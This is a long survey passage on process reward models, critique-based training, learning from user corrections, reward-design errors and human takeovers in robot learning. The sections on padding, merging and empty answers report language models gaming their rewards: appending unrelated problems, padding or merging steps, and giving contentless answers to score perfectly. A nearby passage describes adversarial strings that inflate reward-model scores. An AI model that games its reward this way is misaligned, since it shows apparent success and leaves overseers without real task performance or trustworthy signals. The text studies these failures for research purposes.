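The most direct way to train a process reward model is to have people mark each step of many solutions as right or wrong, but this is expensive. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports that PRM800K, the most widely used set of human labels, needed 800,000 labels to cover 12,000 problems.

Another way to score steps is to estimate the chance of success from each one. A language model finishes the partial solution many times, and the system counts how often the answer is right. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed from step 3 but only 2 of 16 from step 4, the estimate drops from 0.75 to 0.125, and step 4 probably contains a mistake. This method needs problems with known answers but no annotators. A high estimate doesn't guarantee that a step is correct, because the model can recover from a wrong step or reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

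Rahman and colleagues had a model with 32 billion parameters check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step, without using human labels or known answers. A smaller model trained on the results scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, compared with 63.9 when it trained on single checks. A model whose checker had seen the right answers scored 66.4. A checker that knew the answer tended to accept flawed steps whenever the final answer was right.

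Early comparisons favoured step labels, though not on every measure. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues found that training on final answers alone produced about as few wrong answers as training on steps, but more solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues collected PRM800K, a dataset of step labels, and used reward models to select the best of 1,860 solutions to each competition problem. The process reward model's selections were right 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the outcome reward model. However, the model that wrote the solutions was never trained on these scores, so it could not learn to exploit them.

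DeepSeek tried process rewards in reinforcement learning while developing its reasoning model R1 (2025), but dropped them. It found that general reasoning was hard to divide into well-defined steps. It also found it hard to judge whether a step was correct, because automatic labels were unreliable and human labels took too long to collect. It expected any learned process reward to lead to reward hacking, which would require repeatedly retraining the reward model. For mathematics, DeepSeek instead trained R1 with rewards from rules that checked the final answer.

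### Turning step scores into a reward

A process reward model outputs a list of scores, and the engineer has to decide how to combine them. One choice has the guarantee of potential-based shaping. Let $p_i$ be the estimated chance of success after step $i$, and reward each step with

$$r_i = p_i - p_{i-1}$$

This is $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ with the chance of success as the potential and no discounting. Suppose a solution starts at 0.5, rises to 0.8 after a good idea, falls to 0.2 after a sign error and ends with a wrong answer, which sets the last value to 0. The steps earn +0.3, −0.6 and −0.2, for a total of −0.5. A correct solution to the same problem earns +0.5 in total, however many steps it takes. Restating an earlier line leaves the chance of success unchanged, so it earns nothing.

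The guarantee holds only if that last value is the checked result. If training uses the reward model's final estimate instead, the total becomes $p_n - p_0$, and the solver earns more reward by writing solutions that look promising.

Adding up the scores themselves rewards padding. Five steps that score 0.9 each total 4.5, and five trivial restatements double that to 9, so a long wrong solution can score higher than a short correct one. Padding also raises the average. A wrong solution with three good steps out of four averages 0.75, but adding 16 trivial correct steps raises that to 0.95. Extra steps can't raise the minimum score, but a solver can keep it high by writing only steps that can't be wrong.

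Rahman and colleagues tested several combinations using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models. The model wrote a group of 16 solutions to each problem. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. It then makes the tokens (words or parts of words) in above-average solutions more likely and the tokens in the other solutions less likely. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition problems.

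| Reward | Use of the step judgements | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | None | 38.0 |
| Verdict only | The reward model judges every step, but only its final yes or no counts | 41.1 |
| Step-augmented | 40% share of correct steps, 60% verdict | Lowest of the four learned rewards |
| Global Step-Reward | 20% step rewards, each divided by the number of steps, 80% verdict | 41.2 |
| Selective Advantage | Verdict, ignored for correct steps in failed solutions and wrong steps in successful ones | 44.0 |

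The comparison between 44.0% and 41.1% is the best evidence here that step-level credit helps, but it isn't strong because two of the three test sets contain only 30 problems each. Rahman and colleagues' main result, 47.4% across six test sets compared with 43.9% for known answers, comes from the verdict-only reward, so it supports using a reward model that reasons through the steps more than it supports rewarding each step. The written reasoning seems to matter most. With the verdict-only reward, accuracy was 41.1% when the reward model explained its judgements, 34.0% when it judged the steps without explanations, and 33.5% when it judged only the answer.

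### Padding, merging and empty answers

The solvers in these experiments found several ways to earn reward without solving the problem. When Rahman and colleagues put no restrictions on the format of a solution, the solver learned to attempt the problem, then append an unrelated problem that it could solve. The reward model judged the appended problem and gave the solution the maximum score. With the two reward models that judged steps, training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 updates, and accuracy on the tests fell almost to zero. With the model that judged only answers, the same collapse happened after about 400 updates. Requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it prevented this exploit.

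The step-augmented reward led to padding. A problem that the solver answered in 19 steps early in training later took 39, because the solver had begun to split simple additions across several lines. If the reward model marks two steps as wrong in both versions and accepts the answer, the reward rises from 0.96 to 0.98. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so even tiny differences matter when most solutions get the same verdict. Selective Advantage also led to padding in runs without a penalty on steps. As solutions grew longer, the reward model missed more of their mistakes, which left few steps marked wrong for the method to act on.

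With Global Step-Reward, solvers did the opposite and put whole solutions into a single step. Suppose 15 of the 16 solutions in a group each have ten correct steps, and the last puts everything into one correct step. Each ordinary step earns 0.1 and the single step earns 1. The average over all 151 steps is about 0.11, so the ordinary steps are slightly below average. After scaling, the single step has an advantage of about +12, while the first step of an ordinary solution has one of about −0.8. Dividing by the number of steps removed the incentive to pad solutions but created a much stronger incentive to merge steps. This collapse, too, occurred in runs without a penalty on steps.

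In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) removed the verdict and the format rules. They trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, using only the score from one of two published process reward models. Skywork's model estimates the chance of success after each step, and the reward was its last estimate. The other model, from the Qwen family, looks for the first error, and the reward was its lowest step score.

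With Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. With Qwen, the reward reached its maximum within 100 updates, while accuracy fell to zero. The solver had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," whose lowest score is perfect because it contains no mistakes.

Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of Skywork's reward came from style by having another model reword the solutions without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score on new problems from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain depended on wording. The other 57% did not necessarily come from better mathematics, because accuracy had barely changed.

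They also searched for strings of text that raise the score of a flawed solution. A 100-token string raised the smaller Skywork model's average score from 0.305 to 0.924 on problems not used in the search. The same attack raised the larger Skywork model's score only from 0.320 to 0.377 and slightly lowered Qwen's, though Qwen was still vulnerable to the empty answer. Each test used only eight solutions.

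The set-up made these failures likely, because AIME problems are so hard for such a small model that it had little chance of earning the reward by solving them. Rahman and colleagues' solver, which had 7 billion parameters and had first been trained on 113,000 worked solutions, improved with format rules. Tiwari and colleagues recommend checking outcomes as well as steps, but did not test this combination.

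### Learning to give the corrected answer first

A model that reads a critique can often fix its answer on the next attempt, but users would prefer to get the corrected answer on the first. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this.

1. The model receives a problem $x_0$ and writes a first answer.
2. A critic describes in words what is wrong with it.
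3. The model sees the problem, its first answer and the critique, and writes a revised answer $y_1$.
4. The system scores the revised answer, then changes the model's probability of writing $y_1$ when it sees *only the original problem*.

The last step is what moves the improvement to the first attempt. The update follows

$$\big(R(x_0, y_1) - b\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x_0)$$

where $R$ is the reward, $b$ is the average reward of the first answers, and the gradient points towards making $y_1$ more likely. Suppose a quarter of first answers are right and every revised answer is right. Each revised answer then has a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If $b$ were the average of the *revised* answers, as in standard GRPO, every weight would be 1 − 1 = 0, and the model would learn nothing from critiques that worked perfectly.

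A strictly unbiased update would also multiply by the ratio of the answer's probability without the critique to its probability with it. This ratio is the product of the ratios for each token. If each of 200 tokens is 5% less likely without the critique, the ratio is about 0.00004, so most updates are close to zero and a few rare ones dominate. Song and colleagues left the ratio out, and training became more stable and effective.

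Their other method trains the model to predict the critique. This lets it learn from failed attempts, which matters on hard problems where the success reward is nearly always 0. The table compares both methods with ordinary GRPO, trained with rewards for either single answers or whole exchanges that included critiques. Every score is for a first answer, given without feedback. Scores show the fraction of problems solved, except for story writing, which is scored from 1 to 10.

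| Task | Before training | GRPO, single answers | GRPO, with critiques | Learning the revised answer | Predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Shortest path | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Binary matrix | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| MATH500 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Story writing | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

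On most tasks, GRPO with critiques did no better on first answers than GRPO without them. The model had learned to use critiques when it had them, but this did little to improve its first answers. The new methods improved results substantially on puzzles but only slightly on competition mathematics, where the test problems differed more from the training problems.

A model with 235 billion parameters wrote the critiques, and no people took part. The learner had 8 billion parameters, so some of the gain may come from the critic's greater ability. But the content of the critiques clearly mattered, because the method that learns from revised answers did worse when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct.

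In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) trained a student model to respond well to corrections by having it solve problems in conversation with a teacher model that knew the answer. The student received a reward only if it solved the problem within four turns. A comparison model learned from single answers, with four times as many attempts per problem to give it a similar generation budget. The two models did about equally well on their first answers, but the conversation-trained model outperformed the comparison model as the teacher gave more feedback.

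The skill also transferred from mathematics to programming, and to problems that a simulated user revealed one piece at a time. On mathematics problems revealed this way, the original model solved 62.7%, the model trained on single answers 63.7% and the conversation-trained model 69.9%. The conversation-trained model rarely asked questions until Cook and colleagues added an earlier training stage with examples of useful questions, after which it asked for clarification over five times as often as the original model.

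### Learning from real conversations

Real users rarely write careful critiques, but their next message often shows that something went wrong. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turned these replies into a training signal without any reward or critic. The method computes how likely the model was to write each token of its answer, then computes this again with the user's next message added to the prompt as a hint. For token $y_i$ in an answer to conversation $x$, with next message $o$, the signal is

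$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the answer up to that token. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. Suppose the word after "YES" had a probability of 0.6 originally and 0.1 once the model has seen the complaint. Its signal is log(0.1/0.6) ≈ −1.8, so training makes the word less likely. If the user moves on to an unrelated topic, the two probabilities are usually similar and the model barely changes.

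Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on 14,000 real conversations, which an earlier project had selected because users expressed dissatisfaction or asked for changes. They also tried 14,000 conversations chosen at random. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Test | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general helpfulness) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
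| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and they mostly disappear with random conversations. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved by 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on maths and coding. Still, the conversations contained answers from older models, and imitating only those answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. The users' replies evidently contained information that the answers did not.

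Kleine Buening and colleagues report much larger gains when a model adapts to one person's taste, but they used simulated users. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, the model beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons. In that test, one language model both played the user and judged the results, which probably made the preference unusually consistent and easy to learn.

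### Remembering a correction given once

When a user tells an agent to stop leaving temporary files behind, the agent can store the correction as text and read it before later tasks, which is faster than retraining the model. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works, using two months of one real person's exchanges with coding agents. They found 142 cases where an agent had acted against a correction and turned 19 of them into new tasks with 29 checks. Six models attempted the tasks.

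| What the agent received | Checks passed (%) |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 31.6 |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5 |
| Written rules relevant to the task | 54.0 |
| All 29 written rules | 55.0 |
| Relevant rules with explicit criteria, checked during the task | 70.1 |

Even when agents were given the right rule, they broke it almost half the time. Some repeated the rule in their plans but didn't follow it, or treated it as less important than finishing the task.

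Zhou and colleagues built TellOnce, a system that works out whether a correction should last and where it applies, then stores it as a rule. Where possible, it also writes a check for the rule and tests the check on made-up examples before using it. In later tasks, it can block an action or ask for a revision when a check fails.

The main tests used simulated users with three sets of preferences. The agents received corrections during a learning phase and none afterwards. On ClawArena, a set of tasks for AI agents, the model GPT-5.6 Luna violated a preference in 99.8% of test rounds with no memory, 73.6% with the best competing memory system and 34.7% with TellOnce. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, still violated a preference in 68.8% of rounds with TellOnce. Task scores stayed about the same. When Luna received the relevant rules as text without checks, it violated a preference in 49.8%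 of rounds, so the checks account for a substantial part of the benefit.

Corrections about how to do a task well were less reusable than preferences. After learning from simulated feedback on 60 programming tasks, two agents improved their first submissions on new tasks by only 1.6 and 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. The checks also require extra computation, and Zhou and colleagues did not equalise computation between methods.

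### When feedback backfires

A record of failed actions and the resulting error messages can make small models more likely to repeat those actions. Agents usually keep such a record on the assumption that it will prevent repeats. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on software tool calls and program repair. When the models chose among four possible calls, their probability of choosing a particular call rose from 0.06 to 0.54 after they saw it fail.

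To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement of the call. This alone produced 83% of the effect. The models were mostly copying text that was now in their context, and the error message was too weak to stop them.

This explains why some remedies failed. An instruction not to repeat the call left its probability about the same. Deleting the failed attempt multiplied exact repeats by 2.6, because it returned the model to the situation that had produced the mistake. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the copying effect and stopped exact repeats. These results suggest that a correction for a small model should describe the mistake without quoting it. They may not apply to larger models, since the effect weakened with size even within this range, and Song and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter learner often improved after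 a critique.

Corrections can also be wrong. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method cannot check whether a user's complaint is justified, and they warn that people could use it to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. *Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that decides whether to believe a correction. The agent does household tasks in a text-only simulation, where a simulated speaker makes true or false claims about where an object is. The agent can accept the claim, reject it, go and look, or ask the speaker again.

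The agent chooses the option with the lowest expected penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong decision, 0.25 for asking and 0.10 for looking. If the claim is as likely to be true as false, accepting or rejecting it has an expected penalty of 0.5, so the agent looks. If the claim has a 95% chance of being true, accepting it has an expected penalty of 0.05, so the agent accepts it without looking.

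Cheng and colleagues estimated these chances from where objects usually were in the training homes. In 308 test cases, using these estimates lowered the average penalty for actions and questions by about 0.6, compared with treating every claim as equally likely to be true or false. The agent made four wrong decisions, all of which it would have avoided by always going to look. The tests could not show whether going to look was better than relying on asking the speaker, and they made looking unusually reliable by always giving the agent a complete list of what was in a place.

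### Human critiques as step rewards

Written feedback can also become a process reward. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it this way to train reward models that compare two responses, critique each and choose the better one. Training usually rewards only the choice, but with two options a model can choose correctly by luck. Wang and colleagues found that even strong models often supported a correct choice with a bad critique.

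They therefore added a reward for critiques that make the same main points as a person's critique of the same responses. A wrong choice earns 0, a correct choice earns 1, and a correct choice with a similar enough critique earns up to 1 more, so a model can't make up for wrong choices with plausible critiques. Both models they trained this way chose the better response more often than with the outcome reward alone.

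The human critiques also made the reward more accurate. On 49 critiques that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge model assessed 49% correctly by itself and 86% when it compared them with a person's critique. Because human critiques are expensive, Wang and colleagues trained another model to predict the reward where no human critique existed, and kept updating that model as the critiques changed during training.

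None of these experiments compares process rewards with written corrections given equal resources. Rahman and colleagues compared process rewards with outcome rewards, and Song and colleagues did the same for text feedback. Cook and colleagues equalised the amount of text generated, but their comparison model also received only outcome rewards. As in robotics, the two kinds of feedback are also needed at different times. PRM800K required an average of 67 labels per problem before training, while Song and colleagues' method needs a new critique for each new failed answer, which is practical mainly because a model writes it.

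## Studies of the people who design rewards and give corrections

Other models wrote most of the critiques in the language-model experiments, and programs gave many of the corrections in the driving and robot experiments. When people design rewards or give corrections, they make mistakes that models and programs may not.

### Designing a reward for a simple game

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to train an agent for a simple grid game. All were from American research universities, and 17 were PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings.

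In the game, food is in one corner of a small grid and water is in another. The agent's goal is to be fed for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It is fed only if it ate on the previous step, and it can't eat while thirsty. On each step, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again, and it then has to go back to the water. The reward could depend only on hunger and thirst, so the designers had four numbers to choose.

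| Agent's state | Task reward | One expert's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Fed and not thirsty | 1 | 1 |

All the available algorithms could learn from the task reward alone, but 97% of participants added intermediate rewards. Just over half (53%) submitted a reward function that made the wrong behaviour optimal in at least one layout of the grid.

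The expert's reward in the table is one of these. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 per step, or 8.4 over 28 steps. If it instead walks to the food without getting thirsty, eats for ten steps (the average time before thirst returns) and walks back thirsty, it earns only 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7 over the same 28 steps. The best policy is therefore to keep drinking and never eat.

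This expert had graded the four states from worst to best, as 83% of participants did. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One of that 30% said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water, but submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state.

When food and water were in neighbouring corners, which made the task easier, 83% of the submitted reward functions led to the right behaviour. Only 47% did when the food and water were in opposite corners. This supports the assumption of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that a written reward is good evidence of what its designer wants only in the situations the designer had in mind.

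Participants mostly worked by trial and error, trying four reward functions on average. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward this way. Designers who work this way risk tuning the reward to a single algorithm. To test for this, Booth and colleagues trained three standard algorithms on every reward function each participant had tried. Of the 22 participants who had tried several and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better than their submitted one with at least one of the algorithms. With one participant's rejected reward, the agent stayed fed for about 138,000 steps over all of training, compared with about 1,000 with the submitted one.

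This test is easy to fail, because it ignores which algorithm the participant chose, and few rewards suit every algorithm. When Booth and colleagues ranked 107 reward functions by how well each algorithm learned from them, the rankings correlated weakly at best, between −0.08 and 0.25, where 1 would mean the same order. Changing only one algorithm's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 also produced a nearly unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07 across 5,196 reward functions. So when researchers compare algorithms on one fixed reward, the best performer may just be the algorithm that the reward's designer used. However, all these results come from a single game.

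### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Published research has similar problems. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars, ten of them in depth. They developed eight checks for a reward function. Failing any of the first four shows that the function is flawed, while failing any of the others only warns that it may be.

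| Check | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include shaping without a guarantee that it is safe? | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping, and none of the 8 examined in depth discussed a guarantee |
| Does it rank behaviours differently from people? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | 9 of 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenager would cause |
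| Does it contain a loophole that agents learn to use? | One paper reported that its cars kept to the middle of the track even when this was slower |
| Does it leave out an outcome that matters? | No count |
| Does it count the same outcome twice? | No count |
| Did the designer tune it by trial and error? | 8 of the 8 whose authors described the process |
| Is the published description incomplete? | 9 of 10 |

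The second check needs only arithmetic. The reward function in the original paper on the CARLA driving simulator added 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracted 2 if the car moved completely into the other lane, and 0.00002 for total collision damage, which equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. On a one-kilometre trip at 60 km/h, arriving earns 1,000 + 3 = 1,003 and staying parked earns 0. Swerving out of the lane and crashing halfway earns about 500 + 3 − 2 = 501, so the reward is much higher for crashing than for staying parked.

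The MetaDrive reward has the same flaw. Half of a 300-metre trip earns about 150 for progress, and a crash costs at most 5.

For the third check, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. In the most cautious of the nine reward functions, a successful 40-metre trip earns −31, staying parked until time runs out earns −120, and crashing halfway earns about −2,342. (The paper prints −516 for the crash, but its final result follows from −2,342.) If $p$ is the share of trips that succeed, driving and staying parked are equally good when

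$$-31p - 2342(1-p) = -120$$

This gives $p \approx 0.96$, or 25 successful trips for each crash. The reward therefore favours driving even if the car crashes about once per kilometre, roughly 2,000 times the estimated rate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17.

A car trained with a reward that fails these checks may still have driven well. One of the nine papers also concerned a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Designers may set a small crash penalty because an agent that faces a large one early in training can learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

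*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* share three authors, so the evidence on designers comes largely from one group. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) gives designers a measure of how closely a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. The measure can mislead designers if the person's stated preferences differ from what that person really believes.

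### When people take over, and how well they steer

The most detailed evidence on corrections comes from *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026). Eight people who knew how to steer robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL. Across the 24 runs, people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of roughly 200,000 transitions. The researchers also trained a reference agent for each task and used its value estimates to judge every action.

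Simulated correctors often take over when the agent's current action looks clearly worse than the best one, as in the model behind RLIF. The people in this study instead reacted to a lack of progress. By the reference agent's estimates, the robot's actions were about equally good whether or not someone was taking over, but before takeovers the value of the robot's situation had stopped rising or had fallen over several steps. The protocol may have encouraged this, since participants were to step in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress.

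Participants' corrections were often poor in a study by Teegavarapu and colleagues. The study scored each action by dividing the number of steps left to the goal by the number left after the best available action, so a perfect action scores 1 and higher scores are worse. Human demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections averaged 3.16. In 30.1% of takeovers, the person left the robot further from the goal than it had been at the start. The robot advanced as fast as the reference agent would have in only 17% of takeovers. The person's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

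These scores may exaggerate the problem. The reference agent learned its estimates from its own practice, so they may be less accurate in the awkward positions where people tend to take over. People also sometimes corrected towards a different solution, such as gripping an object from the left when the robot was learning to grip it from the right. Either grip would work, but a policy that imitates both may not learn either one properly. Even so, these corrections were too rough for DAgger's guarantee to be useful, because that requires a corrector who is close to optimal.

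### Predicting takeovers

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned their findings into a model of when people intervene. It measures recent progress as the change in the state's value over the last $k$ steps:

$$\Delta_t = V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k})$$

If $\Delta_t$ is below a threshold $\delta$, the simulated person takes over with probability $\alpha$. If not, the probability is a lower number, $\beta$.

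The model that best fit the human data looked back nine steps ($k = 9$) and had a threshold of $\delta = -0.158$. Because the threshold is negative, the model responds mainly when the robot loses progress, not when it merely stands still. They then tested the model on human data they had not used to fit it.

| Model of the person | Predicted takeovers that happened (%) | Actual takeovers predicted (%) |
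|---|---|---|
| Takes over at random, as often as people do | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Reacts to the current action | 11.4 | 44.9 |
| Reacts to recent progress | 17.5 | 60.6 |

The progress model is the best of the three, but more than four in five of its predicted takeovers didn't happen. It was better at predicting which algorithms work with people. Four participants trained six methods on two simulated tasks, and the model ranked the methods in exactly the same order as the human results. The model that reacts to single actions ranked imitation too high. This mismatch is a reason for caution about results from simulated correctors, including RLIF's, although six methods on two tasks is a small test.

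### A bonus for takeovers that doesn't reward mistakes

If human corrections are useful but unreliable, the agent should try them without having to copy them exactly. *Q-OIL* therefore adds a small bonus, 0.025 in most experiments, to each step under human control. On its own, this bonus would reward swerving, as in the earlier driving example, because Q-learning passes it back to the action that led to the takeover.

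Q-OIL prevents this by learning two Q-functions. One predicts only the task reward $r$, and the other adds the bonus $b$ for the current step but takes its prediction of the future from the first:

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

$$Q_{\text{bonus}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + b + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

The policy favours actions with a high $Q_{\text{bonus}}$. In the driving example, $b$ is 1 on human-controlled steps and there is no task reward, so $Q_{\text{task}}$ is 0 everywhere. Each human action has a value of 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 1. The swerve itself earns no bonus, so it has a value of 0 + 0.99 × 0 = 0, the same as driving well. This gives the agent a reason to try what the person did without encouraging it to provoke another takeover.

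The policy also imitates the person's actions, with a low weight. As takeovers become rarer, they make up a smaller share of the stored experience and the bonus matters less. In simulation, success stayed about the same for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. With a single Q-function, large bonuses made the agent fail.

In the tests with four participants, Q-OIL did better than every method from earlier work, while HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. On three tasks with a real arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than other methods', and it required almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised all the training on the real arm, so those results may partly reflect that person's habits.

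Teegavarapu and colleagues also tested Q-OIL on a two-armed robot that started from a pretrained model. The comparison method combined reinforcement learning with imitation of the corrections, but gave no bonus. With Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into a bag's side pocket in 50% of trials, versus 0% with the comparison method, and needed 17 takeovers instead of 36. It poured coffee beans into a beaker in 70% of trials versus 30%, but this difference could easily be due to chance because there were only ten trials per method.

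Q-OIL's lead over other methods was largest with the weakest correctors. When a simulated corrector always succeeded at the task, most methods learned well and even plain imitation was competitive.

### Earlier studies of praise and punishment

Before human takeovers became common in robot learning, researchers studied people who trained agents with evaluative feedback. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people teach a simulated kitchen robot to bake a cake by sending it scores between −1 and 1. On average, 69.8% of the scores were positive. Most people gave more praise than punishment even in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still doing badly.

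Many participants also used the scores to suggest what the robot should do next. The researchers had told them that a score was feedback, but 15 of the 18 praised an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, apparently to get the robot to pick it up. The algorithm could only treat this as praise for what the robot had just done.

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, which learns to predict the score a person would give each action and always picks the action with the highest prediction. TAMER doesn't add up future scores, as an agent would with ordinary rewards, because Knox and Stone assume that the person has already considered an action's long-term effects when scoring it.

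Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, later showed what happens when an agent does add up praise. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for each step towards a goal and −0.5 for each step away. An agent one step from the goal can finish and earn 1. If it steps back and forth for ever instead, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ it earns

$$\frac{-0.5 + 0.99 \times 1}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 24.6$$

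Reaching the goal would not be the better choice even if it earned ten times the usual praise. TAMER corresponds to $\gamma = 0$, so its agent compares only the immediate rewards, +1 and −0.5, and walks to the goal.

Most people would probably cause this problem. In records from earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had given more praise than punishment. Knox and Stone then had 42 people recruited online train an agent to cross a small maze, using discount factors from 0 to 1. Fewer agents reached the goal as the discount factor rose, and those that never reached it had received more praise, relative to punishment, than those that did. Thirty-five of the trainers (83%) gave feedback that created at least one loop an agent could repeat to earn praise for ever.

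Short-sighted learning avoids the loops, but the agent learns only which actions the trainer approves of, not what the goal is. Knox and Stone's other solution was to send the agent back to the start whenever it reached the goal, so that reaching it no longer ended the praise. Agents with $\gamma = 0.99$ then learned about as well as short-sighted ones. When the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successfully trained agents with $\gamma = 0.99$ found another way to the goal, and none with $\gamma$ below 0.9 did. But this solution worked much less well with an algorithm that mainly updated its estimates for nearby states, as many algorithms for larger tasks do.

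Later studies found that experts who write reward functions make much the same mistake as people who press a praise button. Booth and colleagues' participants set the reward for each state by how good it seemed, but the algorithm added up the rewards.

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) compared two kinds of feedback to see which suits people better. Ten people scored a simulated agent's last action and another ten told it what to do next, all without any knowledge of machine learning. Those who recommended actions gave more accurate advice, gave it more often, kept helping for longer and felt that the agent followed their advice better. This fits the behaviour of the cake-baking teachers, who tried to give directions through a channel meant for scores. With only ten people in each group,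 a few unusually keen or careless participants could affect the averages.

A recommendation also contains more information than a verdict of right or wrong, since choosing one of eight actions provides three bits and a verdict provides one. But the adviser has to know a good action to recommend.

### Mistakes in rewards and mistakes in corrections

When a designer makes one mistake in a reward function, it affects every step of training. The agent in the grid game would receive the misplaced reward of 0.3 each time it stayed at the water, and more practice would make it better at collecting that reward. But the designer can look for such a mistake before training begins, for example by spending a few minutes on paper comparing the rewards for a crash and a parked car, and can fix it everywhere by changing one number.

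People who give corrections make many more mistakes than people who design rewards, but each mistake affects fewer situations and later corrections can outweigh it. Suppose a person's action is better than the robot's 60% of the time, which is within the range that Teegavarapu and colleagues found, and the mistakes are independent. The majority of 25 corrections in similar situations would then be right about 85% of the time. Mistakes that follow a pattern don't cancel out, however many corrections the agent receives. For example, an operator who always brakes when in doubt teaches the car to drive slowly.

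One such pattern is the delay between an agent's action and a person's response. In their maze experiments, Knox and Stone assigned each score to what the agent had been doing 0.15 to 0.4 seconds earlier, to allow for human reaction time. But if people take over only after watching progress fade, the decisive mistake may have happened much earlier. RLIF penalises only the transition before the takeover, so it can penalise a harmless action and miss the mistake. PACT goes back to the point where estimated progress began to fall, which fits the human data better.

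Skill limits both reward design and correction, in different ways. The people in the *Q-OIL* experiments gave worse corrections than demonstrations, even though they already knew how to steer a robot. The reward designers had studied reinforcement learning, but half of them failed on a grid with four numbers to set. These results can't show which job is harder, because no group did both on the same task.

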